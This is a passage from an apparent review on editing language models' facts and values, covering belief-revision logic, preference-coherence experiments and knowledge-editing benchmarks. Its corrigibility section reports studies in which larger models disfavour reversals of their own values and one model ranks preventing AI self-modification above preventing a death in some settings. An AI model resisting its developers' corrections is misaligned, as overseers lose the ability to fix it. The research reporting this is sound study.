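All four remove the verdict, but denying the fact gives the model a false belief about Nora. AGM treats both the rule and the fact as sentences the agent can give up, so an editor has to protect the facts explicitly. A test that checks only whether the model still thinks Nora must help could not detect the false belief.

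Courts sometimes change a verdict by changing a concept. Maranhão and colleagues describe a system in which the police may examine property with a search order but need a separate interception order to read communications. Text messages on a phone are communications, but they are also stored data, which counts as property. If the police have only a search order, the rules both permit and forbid them to read the messages. Maranhão and colleagues list five rules, three of them definitions, and deleting any one would remove the conflict. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice treated the messages as communications in 2014 and as stored data in 2016. In a similar case, the US Supreme Court made an exception for the contents of phones.

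Changing the definition of a search leaves all the rules about searches in place but can change how many cases they apply to. An edit that preserves as many rules as possible therefore may not preserve as many verdicts as possible. A model that stopped counting "I'll be there" as a promise would still hold that promises must be kept, but it would excuse many more people for not showing up.

Alchourrón and Makinson showed that ranking a code's regulations can single out one result where a repeal would otherwise leave several. Entrenchment ranks beliefs for the same purpose. Lawyers already have criteria for ranking rules: a rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority, a later rule over an earlier one, and a more specific rule over a more general one. These criteria can conflict. Maranhão and colleagues imagine a new law that lets road operators use roadsides commercially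 and an older law that lets electricity companies use them for power lines. The newer law prevails by date, but the older one arguably prevails because it is more specific. No one has enacted even partial ranking criteria like these for honesty, kindness and loyalty.

It also matters whether a code states a rule or only implies it. In another of their examples, a code says that people become legally competent at 14, which implies an age limit of 14 in criminal law. A second code has the same rules but also states the limit separately. The two codes impose the same duties until the legislature raises the age of competence to 16. The limit then rises to 16 in the first code, but the second still has its separate rule about 14, and judges have to decide how the two rules fit together. Abe and Bob differed in the same way about the steel subsidy. Two models that both condemn the lie about the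 scarf would also differ in this way if one derives the verdict from honesty and the other holds it separately.

### Revising rules that are neither true nor false

AGM deals with sentences that can be true or false, but a law that closes large shops on Sundays is neither. Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2016), in *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules*, and Stolpe (2010), in *Norm-system revision*, therefore represent a rule as a pair $(a, x)$, which means that $x$ is required in circumstances $a$. In the simplest version, a code $G$ requires the following in circumstances $a$:

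$$\mathrm{out}(G, a) = \mathrm{Cn}(G(\mathrm{Cn}(a)))$$

Here $\mathrm{Cn}(a)$ is the set of everything that follows from the circumstances $a$. Applying $G$ gives the requirements of every rule whose condition is in that set, and the outer $\mathrm{Cn}$ adds whatever follows from those requirements.

Recovery is the AGM postulate most badly affected. Under it, removing an item and adding it back restores the original state. Here $p$ means "she promised", $t$ means "the matter is trivial" and $k$ means "she does what she promised". The general rule $(p, k)$ implies the narrower rule $(p \wedge t, k)$, because a duty to keep all promises includes the trivial ones. An editor who wants to remove the duty to keep trivial promises must therefore also remove the general rule, which would otherwise restore it. The duty to keep important promises, $(p \wedge \neg t, k)$, can stay.

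Now suppose the editor restores the duty to keep trivial promises. The code again covers both trivial and important promises, but the general rule doesn't return, so recovery fails. The simplest logic doesn't allow reasoning by cases, so neither narrower rule applies when the only given fact is that she promised. Maranhão and colleagues report a proof by Boella and colleagues that, in this logic, no way of removing rules satisfies closure, inclusion, vacuity, success and recovery together. The same is true if one duty can trigger another. The five postulates are compatible in a logic that allows reasoning by cases, because the general rule then follows from the narrower ones. As with beliefs, replacing one rule with another doesn't require recovery, so the postulates for revision still hold.

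The example also shows how minimal change can create an exception. If the editor works with everything the code implies, removing the duty to keep trivial promises leaves the duty to keep important ones. If the editor works only with a written list that contains the general rule, deleting that rule removes both duties. An operation called refinement avoids this loss by first adding the two narrower rules to the list, then deleting the general rule and the unwanted narrow one.

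Stolpe replaces recovery with two weaker postulates. Local Recovery states that if $a$ implies $c$, then after the repeal of $(a, b)$, adding $(c, b)$ restores everything the code used to require in circumstances $c$. Input Dependence limits how far a repeal can spread:

$$\text{If repealing } (a, b) \text{ also removes } (c, d), \text{ then } a \text{ implies } c.$$

Repealing the duty to keep trivial promises can remove a rule about promises in general, since every trivial promise is a promise. It can't remove a rule about answering questions truthfully, because a person can make a trivial promise without being asked a question. This nearly proves behavioural locality for rules.

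Under Input Dependence, however, repealing the general rule $(p, k)$ leaves both narrower rules in place, because "she promised" implies neither that the matter is trivial nor that it is important. Every actual promise concerns either a trivial matter or an important one, so a model that followed the amended code would still keep all its promises. If the logic allowed reasoning by cases, the editor would have to give up at least one of the narrower rules, which would violate Input Dependence.

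Stolpe also explains that this locality comes from treating norms as arbitrary stipulations, with no necessary connection between a rule's condition and what it requires. That assumption suits a Sunday trading law and fits the Humean picture of values, but a defender of reflective equilibrium would reject it for morality. The duties to keep trivial promises and to avoid white lies might both rest on the idea that small matters deserve as much strictness as large ones. Someone who gave up one duty because they rejected that idea would have grounds to reconsider the other, even though the two duties' conditions are logically independent.

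Extensionality, the postulate that equivalent inputs have the same result, needs a smaller correction. The rules "If it rains, take an umbrella or don't" and "If it snows, take an umbrella or don't" are equivalent in the logic because neither requires anything. But adding a rule starts with removing conflicting duties, for rainy days in the first case and snowy days in the second. Stolpe therefore applies the postulate only to new rules whose conditions are also equivalent.

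### When two duties conflict

Someone whose beliefs contradict each other has to give something up, but conflicting duties can both be worth keeping. Stolpe describes a volunteer who must help the fire brigade if there is a fire and the Red Cross if there is an avalanche. If both happen at once in distant places, the volunteer can't fulfill both duties. It was still reasonable to take them on, and dropping either would leave people without the volunteer's help on days when only that disaster occurs.

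The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen eventually gave up his earlier view that a conflict of norms is as meaningless as a logical contradiction. Stolpe calls a code inconsistent only if it requires the impossible in all circumstances. If a code does so only when a fire and an avalanche happen at once, that combination is a situation to avoid. Maranhão and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which none of the conditions named in the rules may lead to contradictory requirements. The volunteer's code meets this standard, because a fire alone or an avalanche alone causes no conflict. A code that required people both to keep and to break every promise would not. Under Stolpe's definition, that code would be consistent and would imply only that nobody should make promises.

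Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that conflicts between obligations differ from conflicts between beliefs. People who discover that two of their beliefs conflict have reason to doubt at least one of them, but a person who acts on one of two conflicting obligations may still regret failing the other, because the conflict has not shown it to be false.

A model can therefore accept a duty to spare people's feelings without giving up its duty to be honest, even though the two conflict over the scarf. Consistency requires fewer changes here than it did in the Eiffel Tower example. But to answer the user, the model still has to decide which duty takes priority. Once it ranks its overall choices, the limits on changing a transitive ranking apply again.

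### How far an edit should spread

These views lead to different expectations about the model that learns to permit white lies. On the Humean view, if the editor has weakened honesty as a final value, the model should become more tolerant of lies in general, including lies to avoid blame at work. Its attitudes to fairness and promises should stay the same, unless they share a cause with its honesty. If the editor has instead changed the model's belief about which lies do harm, the model should become more tolerant only of the lies that now seem harmless to it.

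Reflective equilibrium predicts that the change will spread to other cases covered by the justification for the exception. A model that permits lies when they spare feelings and nobody relies on them should approve of praising the neighbour's paintings but still condemn praising a bad business plan to someone about to invest in it. If its reason was instead that small matters don't deserve strictness, it should also become more relaxed about trivial promises.

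Holists expect verdicts to be less regular, because they depend on how the considerations in each situation combine. Two lies told from the same motive might receive different verdicts, and no short principle would predict every verdict. Someone editing a model's values would therefore have to test many combinations of motive, stakes and relationship.

None of these views implies that a model edited to permit white lies should also start to approve of theft. That would make sense only if the model had objected to lying and stealing for the same reason, such as a general respect for rules, and the edit had removed that reason.

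## The doubt that models have settled values to edit

The predictions about white lies all assume that the model had one set of values before the edit. Theories of revision assume the same. AGM starts from one consistent belief set, Haret and Wallner from one ranking, and a legislator from one code. But a language model learns from text by millions of people who disagree about lying, and it may never have combined their views into one position. If it hasn't, there is no single starting point from which to measure a minimal change.

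### Agent, simulator or database

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* compares three ways to think about a language model: as an agent, a simulator, or a database. An agent has beliefs and keeps them more or less consistent. A simulator produces the text that various agents would write, so any beliefs belong to the character it is playing at the time. A database stores what people put into it, including contradictions, and the people who built it are responsible for any inconsistency.

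Editing a model's attitude to white lies means something different under each view. If the model is an agent, it has one attitude, and the editor changes it. If it is a simulator, it might condemn white lies when it writes as a strict philosopher and approve of them when it writes as a tactful aunt, and the usual triple doesn't specify which character's attitude to edit. If it is a database, it might contain both "lying is always wrong" and "a white lie can be kind", and an editor who replaces one entry has no reason to change the other.

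On the simulator view, some answers should stay the same after an edit even though they contradict the new value. Immanuel Kant condemned lying even to a murderer, so if a student asks for Kant's opinion of white lies, a model edited to permit them should still answer that he condemned them. Changing that answer would add a factual error about Kant.

### Whether training steps amount to a change of mind

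Even a model with one coherent set of beliefs might have no procedure for revising them. A typical edit takes a few training steps that make a new answer more likely. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* points out that this closely resembles ordinary next-word prediction, which has little to do with working out what else must change. The pre-training text and the human ratings that developers use afterwards are both fixed, so neither stage rewards a model for taking in a new fact and revising its other beliefs to fit.

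Preference training rewards better answers, but it doesn't reward a model for reconsidering its view of flattery after an edit changes its view of white lies. If coherent models are possible at all, some setting of the weights would make the edited model's values coherent, but a few training steps may not reach it.

There is some evidence that models learn a procedure for revising beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models sometimes relied more during fine-tuning on data that helped them answer later questions. This resembles deciding how much to trust a source, which is one part of belief revision, but it doesn't show that models also work out the consequences of what they accept.

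### Confidence in words and in probabilities

A model that is 80% sure of the title of Beyoncé's latest album can express this in two ways. It can give the title a probability of 80%, or it can always produce the title followed by "I am 80% sure". An edit that raises the title's probability may leave the model's stated confidence unchanged, and nobody knows which of the two better reflects what a given model has learned.

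Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose a measure based on probabilities. They ask the model whether a claim $p$ is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways to agree, $as(p)$, and of all the ways to disagree, $ds(p)$, and define the model's confidence as

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model, when asked whether white lies are acceptable, agrees with probability 0.54, disagrees with probability 0.06 and otherwise answers that it depends. The formula leaves out the "it depends" answers, so it gives a confidence of 0.9. Leaving out evasive answers makes sense for a question about an album, but on a moral question "it depends" may be the model's actual view, and a holist such as Dancy would often consider it correct.

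### The case for holding models to coherence

Hofweber and colleagues argue that some models do fall under norms of coherence. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining something false is not a mistake. After pre-training alone, a model's internal states succeed if they help to predict text, whether or not the text is true, so they conclude that such a model has no beliefs and is "arational", like a toaster. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give these states a second aim, truth. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model whose states aim at truth ought to avoid them.

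On this account, an edit changes a model from outside rather than through its own reasoning. The norm of coherence still applies to the resulting state, however it came about. This supports using theories of revision to judge edited models, even if nothing like revision took place inside them.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained for truthfulness has also learned from contradictory text, so when it contradicts itself, the contradiction may be a failure of rationality or an accurate reflection of its training data. To tell which, researchers would have to train models on text whose consistency they control, as *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* does on a small scale.

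The argument doesn't extend directly to values, because it depends on truth, and on the Humean view basic desires can't be true or false. Hofweber and colleagues leave desires for later work. A parallel argument could start from character. Developers train chatbots to answer as one helpful assistant. If that training gives a model the aim of being one consistent character, then a model whose values change from one conversation to the next falls short of its aim. Experiments are needed to find out whether training has produced such a character.

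### How coherent current models are

Most of these experiments have a model repeatedly choose between two options and check whether one ranking can explain the choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models, including GPT 5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose which of two questions to answer and then had to answer it, so the choice had a consequence. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circular preferences.

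Some of this trend may come from weaker models that favour an option because of its position in the prompt. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions. For a second set of choices, between work assignments, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. These preferences are also about tasks, and a model that reliably prefers explaining a concept to giving relationship advice may still have no settled view on lying.

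Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) included moral choices in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* and reached a less reassuring result. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with pairs drawn from 50 items. In one task, the model decided which of two people a runaway car should hit. In another, it picked the funnier of two jokes. In the last two, which had factual answers, it chose which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

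If a model has one ranking and merely makes random errors, its choices should follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of trials in which the model picks $i$ over $j$. Whenever $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half,

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk})$$

All seven models broke this rule more than random error could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

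Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent by itself. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

- honesty, kindness, loyalty
- kindness, loyalty, honesty
- loyalty, honesty, kindness

The language model then puts honesty above kindness, kindness above loyalty, and loyalty above honesty, each two thirds of the time. Together these preferences form a circle, although no answer came from a circular ranking. In Hansson's account, someone holds a preference only if all of their rankings agree on it, so the language model would have no settled preference among the three values.

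An editor could make this model favour honesty over loyalty without changing any of the rankings. If the first ranking determined 60% of answers and the other two 20% each, honesty would beat loyalty 60% of the time and the circle would disappear. The edit would pass a test that counts majorities, but users would still get answers that put loyalty ahead of honesty in 40% of conversations.

A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.57 for human participants and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B. The mixture only describes the choices, so several rankings need not mean several moral outlooks. The effective number was 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, where only one ranking is correct. Confusion about the facts seems a more likely explanation for that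 result than conflicting perspectives. The method also becomes less reliable at around five rankings, so the highest figures are rough.

### The same choice in a different setting

A model could be coherent when asked directly and still choose differently while doing a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in five settings: a direct question, or a request to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The choices involved 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in different regions, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the model itself.

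The overall ranking of outcomes changed little between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The models' exchange rates, meaning how much one outcome is worth in terms of another, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

Rewording a question changes a model's preferences less than changing the setting does. When Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B compare countries, a new setting changed its choices significantly in 37% of tests and a paraphrase in 10%. Other studies also find preferences fairly stable under rewording. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), the film rankings of four larger models correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 across similar wordings. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*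 (Huang and Diggans, 2026) found that choices of flights, restaurants and products depended more on the model than on the wording. Models vary widely in their sensitivity to the setting. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that some of 30 models changed their preference for long-term options by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others barely changed.

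Of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least. More capable models may therefore be more consistent within one setting and adapt more to each one, although five models are too few to establish a trend. Adapting isn't necessarily incoherent. A model that drafts a Reddit post may be choosing what the user would want to post, and the experiment can't distinguish that from a change in the model's own preferences.

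### Forced choices and neutral answers

The idea that exchange rates belong to a model comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They made 23 models choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and gave each outcome $i$ an average utility $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$. The predicted probability that a model picks outcome $i$ over outcome $j$ is then

$$p_{ij} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_i - m_j}{\sqrt{v_i + v_j}}\right)$$

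Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a larger gap in utility makes the choice more predictable. The formula fitted the choices of larger models better, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems, some of them disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

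Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries, using GPT-4o and two response scales. On a four-point scale that forced a preference, GPT-4o again favoured some countries, but on a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair. In a separate survey of five models, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the full text often changed answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

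The neutral answers don't show that the forced choices were meaningless. Someone may have no opinion about two pens and still always pick up the blue one. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny having any preference if asked directly. An editor again faces the problem that a model's words and its probabilities can differ. GPT-4o's stated principle is already that all lives have equal value, so editing that principle would change nothing, while editing its forced choices might not affect anything it does outside such tests.

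In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Work for an outcome the model ranked highly was better than work for one it ranked low only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since urging them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. A coherent ranking is therefore weak evidence of what a model is disposed to work for, and an edit that reverses the ranking may leave that disposition unchanged.

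### Whose value an edit changes

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences that a model's characters share. They found a direction in the activations of Gemma-3-27B that predicts which tasks the model will choose as its default assistant. The same direction partly predicted the choices of an "evil" character, whose preferences ran slightly opposite to the assistant's. When they pushed the activations along this direction for one task and against it for the other, six prompted characters went from choosing the first task about 5% of the time to about 95%.

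One edit can therefore affect several characters at once, but it does not necessarily give them the same value. The direction seems to represent how much the current character likes something. In open-ended conversation, strengthening it made the evil character more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters. The shared direction may also be specific to some models, since steering did not work the same way on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

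### What a failed edit may mean

An edited model might permit white lies when asked about them directly but condemn them in a school essay. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* lists three possible causes of such a failure: the editing method may be faulty, the model may be unable to keep its commitments consistent, or the model may be imitating the different people who wrote its training data.

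Testing the model before the edit can help tell these apart. If its answers already formed cycles within one setting, the edit didn't cause the inconsistency. If they were consistent within each setting but differed between settings, the model may be imitating different speakers or adapting to each task. If they were stable across settings and became inconsistent only after the edit, the editing method is the most likely cause. The tests before and after the edit have to use the same settings. Otherwise, an exchange rate may seem to have doubled only because one test used a bare question and the other a Reddit post.

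### Whether a model should accept every edit

Finally, a model might keep its old value because it ought to. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* calls a model corrigible if people can change its behaviour even when it has an incentive not to. A completely corrigible model would accept any edit, as AGM's success postulate requires.

Developers have good reason to want this for their own edits, since they may discover that a model's deepest commitments are wrong. But the edits that would test it best are the hardest to judge. If a model accepts that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese or that they lied about bringing back rock. If it accepts that suffering is good, it is equally unclear whether it should oppose painkillers and whether it should still count cruelty as a vice.

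A model should also resist some edits, such as a user's claim in a prompt that cruelty to animals is harmless, or an attacker's fine-tuning to remove its safeguards. The model could resist by expressing doubt about the claim, or its weights could be built to be hard to retrain for harmful uses. The usual triple doesn't record who is making the edit or with what authority.

Mazeika and colleagues measured models' attitudes to changes in their values by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models disfavoured reversals of their strong preferences more. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show models resisting actual edits, and the attitude also depends on the setting. Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school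 essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other settings.

A standard for editing values therefore has to specify whose edits a model should accept. One option is to require that a developer's changes to the weights succeed, and to apply screened revision, with its protected core, to users' prompts. A benchmark that doesn't distinguish between the two would give its highest reliability score to a model that adopts any moral view a user proposes.

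## Do edited facts stay local?

Factual edits can be imprecise, although people who hope to edit a model's values as precisely as its facts assume otherwise. After an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's city to Rome, the model may still place the tower in France, which is a missed ripple effect, or may place the Louvre in Rome too, which is a side effect. The usual tests of reliability, generalization and locality can detect the side effect but not the missed ripple effect, so a method can do well on all three and still leave the model giving contradictory answers.

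### Six tests of an edit's consequences

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits that tests for both failures. They took thousands of facts from the online database Wikidata and wrote rules for 54 relations to work out what else each edit should change. This gave an average of about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. In their main example, an edit gives the musician Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe.

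| Criterion | What should be true after the edit | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling. | Missed ripple effect |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's. | Missed ripple effect |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe. | Missed ripple effect |
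| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, has the new sibling too. | Missed ripple effect |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. | Side effect |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before. | Side effect |

The last row involves a hidden choice about entrenchment. One of the benchmark's rules is that siblings share a mother, so if the two men had different mothers, one man's mother must change. The expected answer is right only if Carminowe's mother is the one who changes.

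Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that edit weights: ROME, MEMIT and MEND. They counted only successful edits and questions about facts the model had stated correctly before the edit, so the scores measure how successful edits affect the model's other answers. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL on four of the criteria.

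| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

With all three methods, the model missed most of the ripple effects and gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the questions about properties of the same subject that should have stayed the same. These side effects may occur because ROME and MEMIT index a layer's memory with keys that represent subjects. A question about Prince's mother uses much the same key as one about his siblings, so changing the output for that key can affect both answers. Locality tests that cover only other subjects, such as the Louvre, can't detect these side effects.

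Edits to facts about popular subjects more often failed to update the related facts that should have changed too. After ROME edits, GPT-J passed 53.8% of the logical generalization tests for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that facts about popular subjects are harder to edit because more other facts depend on them.

In-context editing did better than any of the weight edits. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". This method beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. For popular subjects, LLaMA's score rose from 22.0% to 57.2% on logical generalization and from 20.6% to 78.0% on relation specificity.

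Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers for each combination of model and method. When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model gave its original answer only 20.5% of the time. In 45% of cases it avoided the question with phrases such as "a mystery", and in 34.5% it named something wrong or produced unrelated text. So when an implied fact doesn't update correctly, the model often stops giving the old answer too.

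MQuAKE, a benchmark published the same year by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, focuses on multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine an edited fact with others. One example is "Which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" After a model is edited to place the tower in Rome, its answer should change from the Seine to the Tiber. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* cites both benchmarks as evidence that edited models give inconsistent answers.

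### Why some ripple effects occur and others don't

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for an explanation in how models store facts. The gradient of an answer's probability shows which changes to the weights would make that answer more likely. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient for fact $x$, the probability of fact $y$ changes by approximately

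$$\eta\,\nabla P(x) \cdot \nabla P(y)$$

If the two gradients point the same way, making $x$ more likely also makes $y$ more likely. If they are at right angles, $y$ hardly changes. Qin and colleagues measured the angle between them with

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

where $q$ is a question, $a$ its original answer and $\theta$ the model's weights. They edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 with ROME and MEMIT and tested the results on RippleEdits. The more similar two facts' gradients were, the more successfully an edit carried over from one to the other, with a correlation as high as 0.85.

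This gradient similarity doesn't always match the logical relationship between statements. After an edit made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, so an edit that strengthened one also strengthened the other. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" again instead of "Arabic". In the bilingual model Baichuan, by contrast, the gradients for the same fact in Chinese and English had a similarity near zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

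The evidence is only correlational, and it helps explain only one of the two failures. Qin and colleagues found no significant link between gradient similarity and how much an edit changed facts that should have stayed the same.

### Comparing an edited model with a Bayesian reasoner

RippleEdits tests consequences that follow from an edit with certainty, but an edit makes many other consequences only more or less likely. Someone who learns that an animal is a vertebrate should change how likely they think it is to be venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. The right amount also depends on what they believed before, and nobody knows this for a large commercial model. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* avoids both problems by using an artificial world in which the researchers controlled all of the model's training data.

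They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about 100,000 facts based on Wikidata. Some of these facts depend on others. For example, a person's education affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their likely citizenship. The corpus is deliberately noisy, so of the ten simple sentences about each fact, only six or more are correct. It also contains sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences that call a claim true or false. They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

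They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus to calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe. For a subject $s$ and relation $r$, it counts how often each answer $o$ appears:

$$P(o \mid s, r) = \frac{\alpha_o + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (\alpha_{o'} + n_{o'})}$$

Here $n_o$ is the number of sentences that give the answer $o$, and $\alpha_o$ is a starting count that represents the belief before any evidence. For a dependent relation $r_d$, such as occupation, the model averages over the possible answers $o_u$ to the relation it depends on, $r_u$, such as education:

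$$P(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} P(o_d \mid r_u, o_u)\, P(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

Suppose 70% of university A's graduates become politicians, compared with 10% of university B's. A model that assigns a 95% probability to a woman having attended B, and 5% to her having attended A, should assign a 13% probability to her being a politician. If an edit swaps the probabilities for A and B, the probability that she is a politician should rise to 67%. It would be a mistake for the model to leave it at 13% or raise it to 100%.

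The researchers edited the transformer with a low-rank adapter that works almost like ROME in this setting. They compared its probabilities with the Bayesian model's on 5,000 test cases. The table covers the edits that should also have changed the answer to a dependent question. The error is the average absolute difference between the two models' probabilities.

| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
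|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| A dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edits always succeeded and barely affected other subjects, so they would have passed the usual tests. But when an edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model gave the new correct answer only 1% of the time. For example, one edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not give the new answer. Across all the edits, including those that should not have changed the dependent answer, accuracy on dependent facts fell from 93% to 76%, and the error rose from 0.24 to 0.27.

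The edited model was also logically incoherent. It gave a high probability to the claim about Coates's new university but not to the sentence saying that this claim is true. Over all edits, the average gap between these two probabilities grew from 0.40 to 0.52. Errors on sentences with "and" and "or" stayed at 0.34 and 0.21, and the error on "not" rose only from 0.22 to 0.23. Most of this incoherence existed before the edits, because the model had never properly learned what the connectives mean. A larger model might have learned this, and it might also have handled the edits better.

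### Side effects that the usual scores miss

In that small transformer, nearly all the failures were missed ripple effects. In larger models, side effects may be more common than published locality scores suggest. Liu and colleagues point out that a popular test checks only whether the old answer is still more probable than the new one. A model could drift towards other answers and still pass.

Another common score is the share of the reference answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the preceding ones. This partly measures fluency, because after "Massachusetts" a model may predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. When Liu and colleagues selected questions on which Llama 3 8B disagreed with the reference answer, the model still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly.

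To find out how much these scores miss, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch. They repeated this with five settings for how strongly MEMIT protects old knowledge, the strongest 10,000 times the weakest. Scores on the test that compares old and new answers varied little, from 87.1% to 89.7%. But the model's most likely next token after an unrelated question was the same as before the edits in 74.1% to 95.4% of cases, depending on the setting.

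The discrepancy was larger on a second set of questions unrelated to the edits. At MEMIT's usual setting, the edits changed the model's most likely first token on more than half of these questions, yet the token score rose from 38.5% to 43.4%.

The new measure counts a switch from "MIT" to "Massachusetts" as a change even though the answer is the same, so some of the drift may be harmless rewording. The figures are also for 2,000 simultaneous edits, and a single edit should do less damage.

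### Planning an edit's consequences in advance

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured the two failures separately on GPT-J. For each edit, they listed nearby facts that should change and nearby facts that should not. These are their results for four methods, including GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to help an edit spread:

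| Method | Facts that should change and did | Facts that should stay but became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

AlphaEdit disturbed the most facts, although its projection protects a sample of 100,000 facts from across Wikipedia. That protection evidently does little for the facts closest to the edit. Side effects were also more common where the facts that should have stayed the same had keys close together.

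Huang, Liu and colleagues argue that methods should plan for both failures together, because the same change to the weights causes both. Their own method, JNO, starts with a list of facts to change and a list of facts to preserve. It then chooses an output $v_i$ for the edited fact and for each fact that should change with it, by minimising

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

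The first term makes each new answer $o_i^*$ likely. The second keeps each output close to the current one, $Wk_i$, with a larger penalty $d_i$ when the fact's key resembles the key of a fact to preserve. The third keeps outputs similar when their keys are similar, as measured by $s_{ij}$, because one matrix can't easily return very different outputs for nearly identical keys. If the planned outputs don't produce the right answers, JNO abandons the edit.

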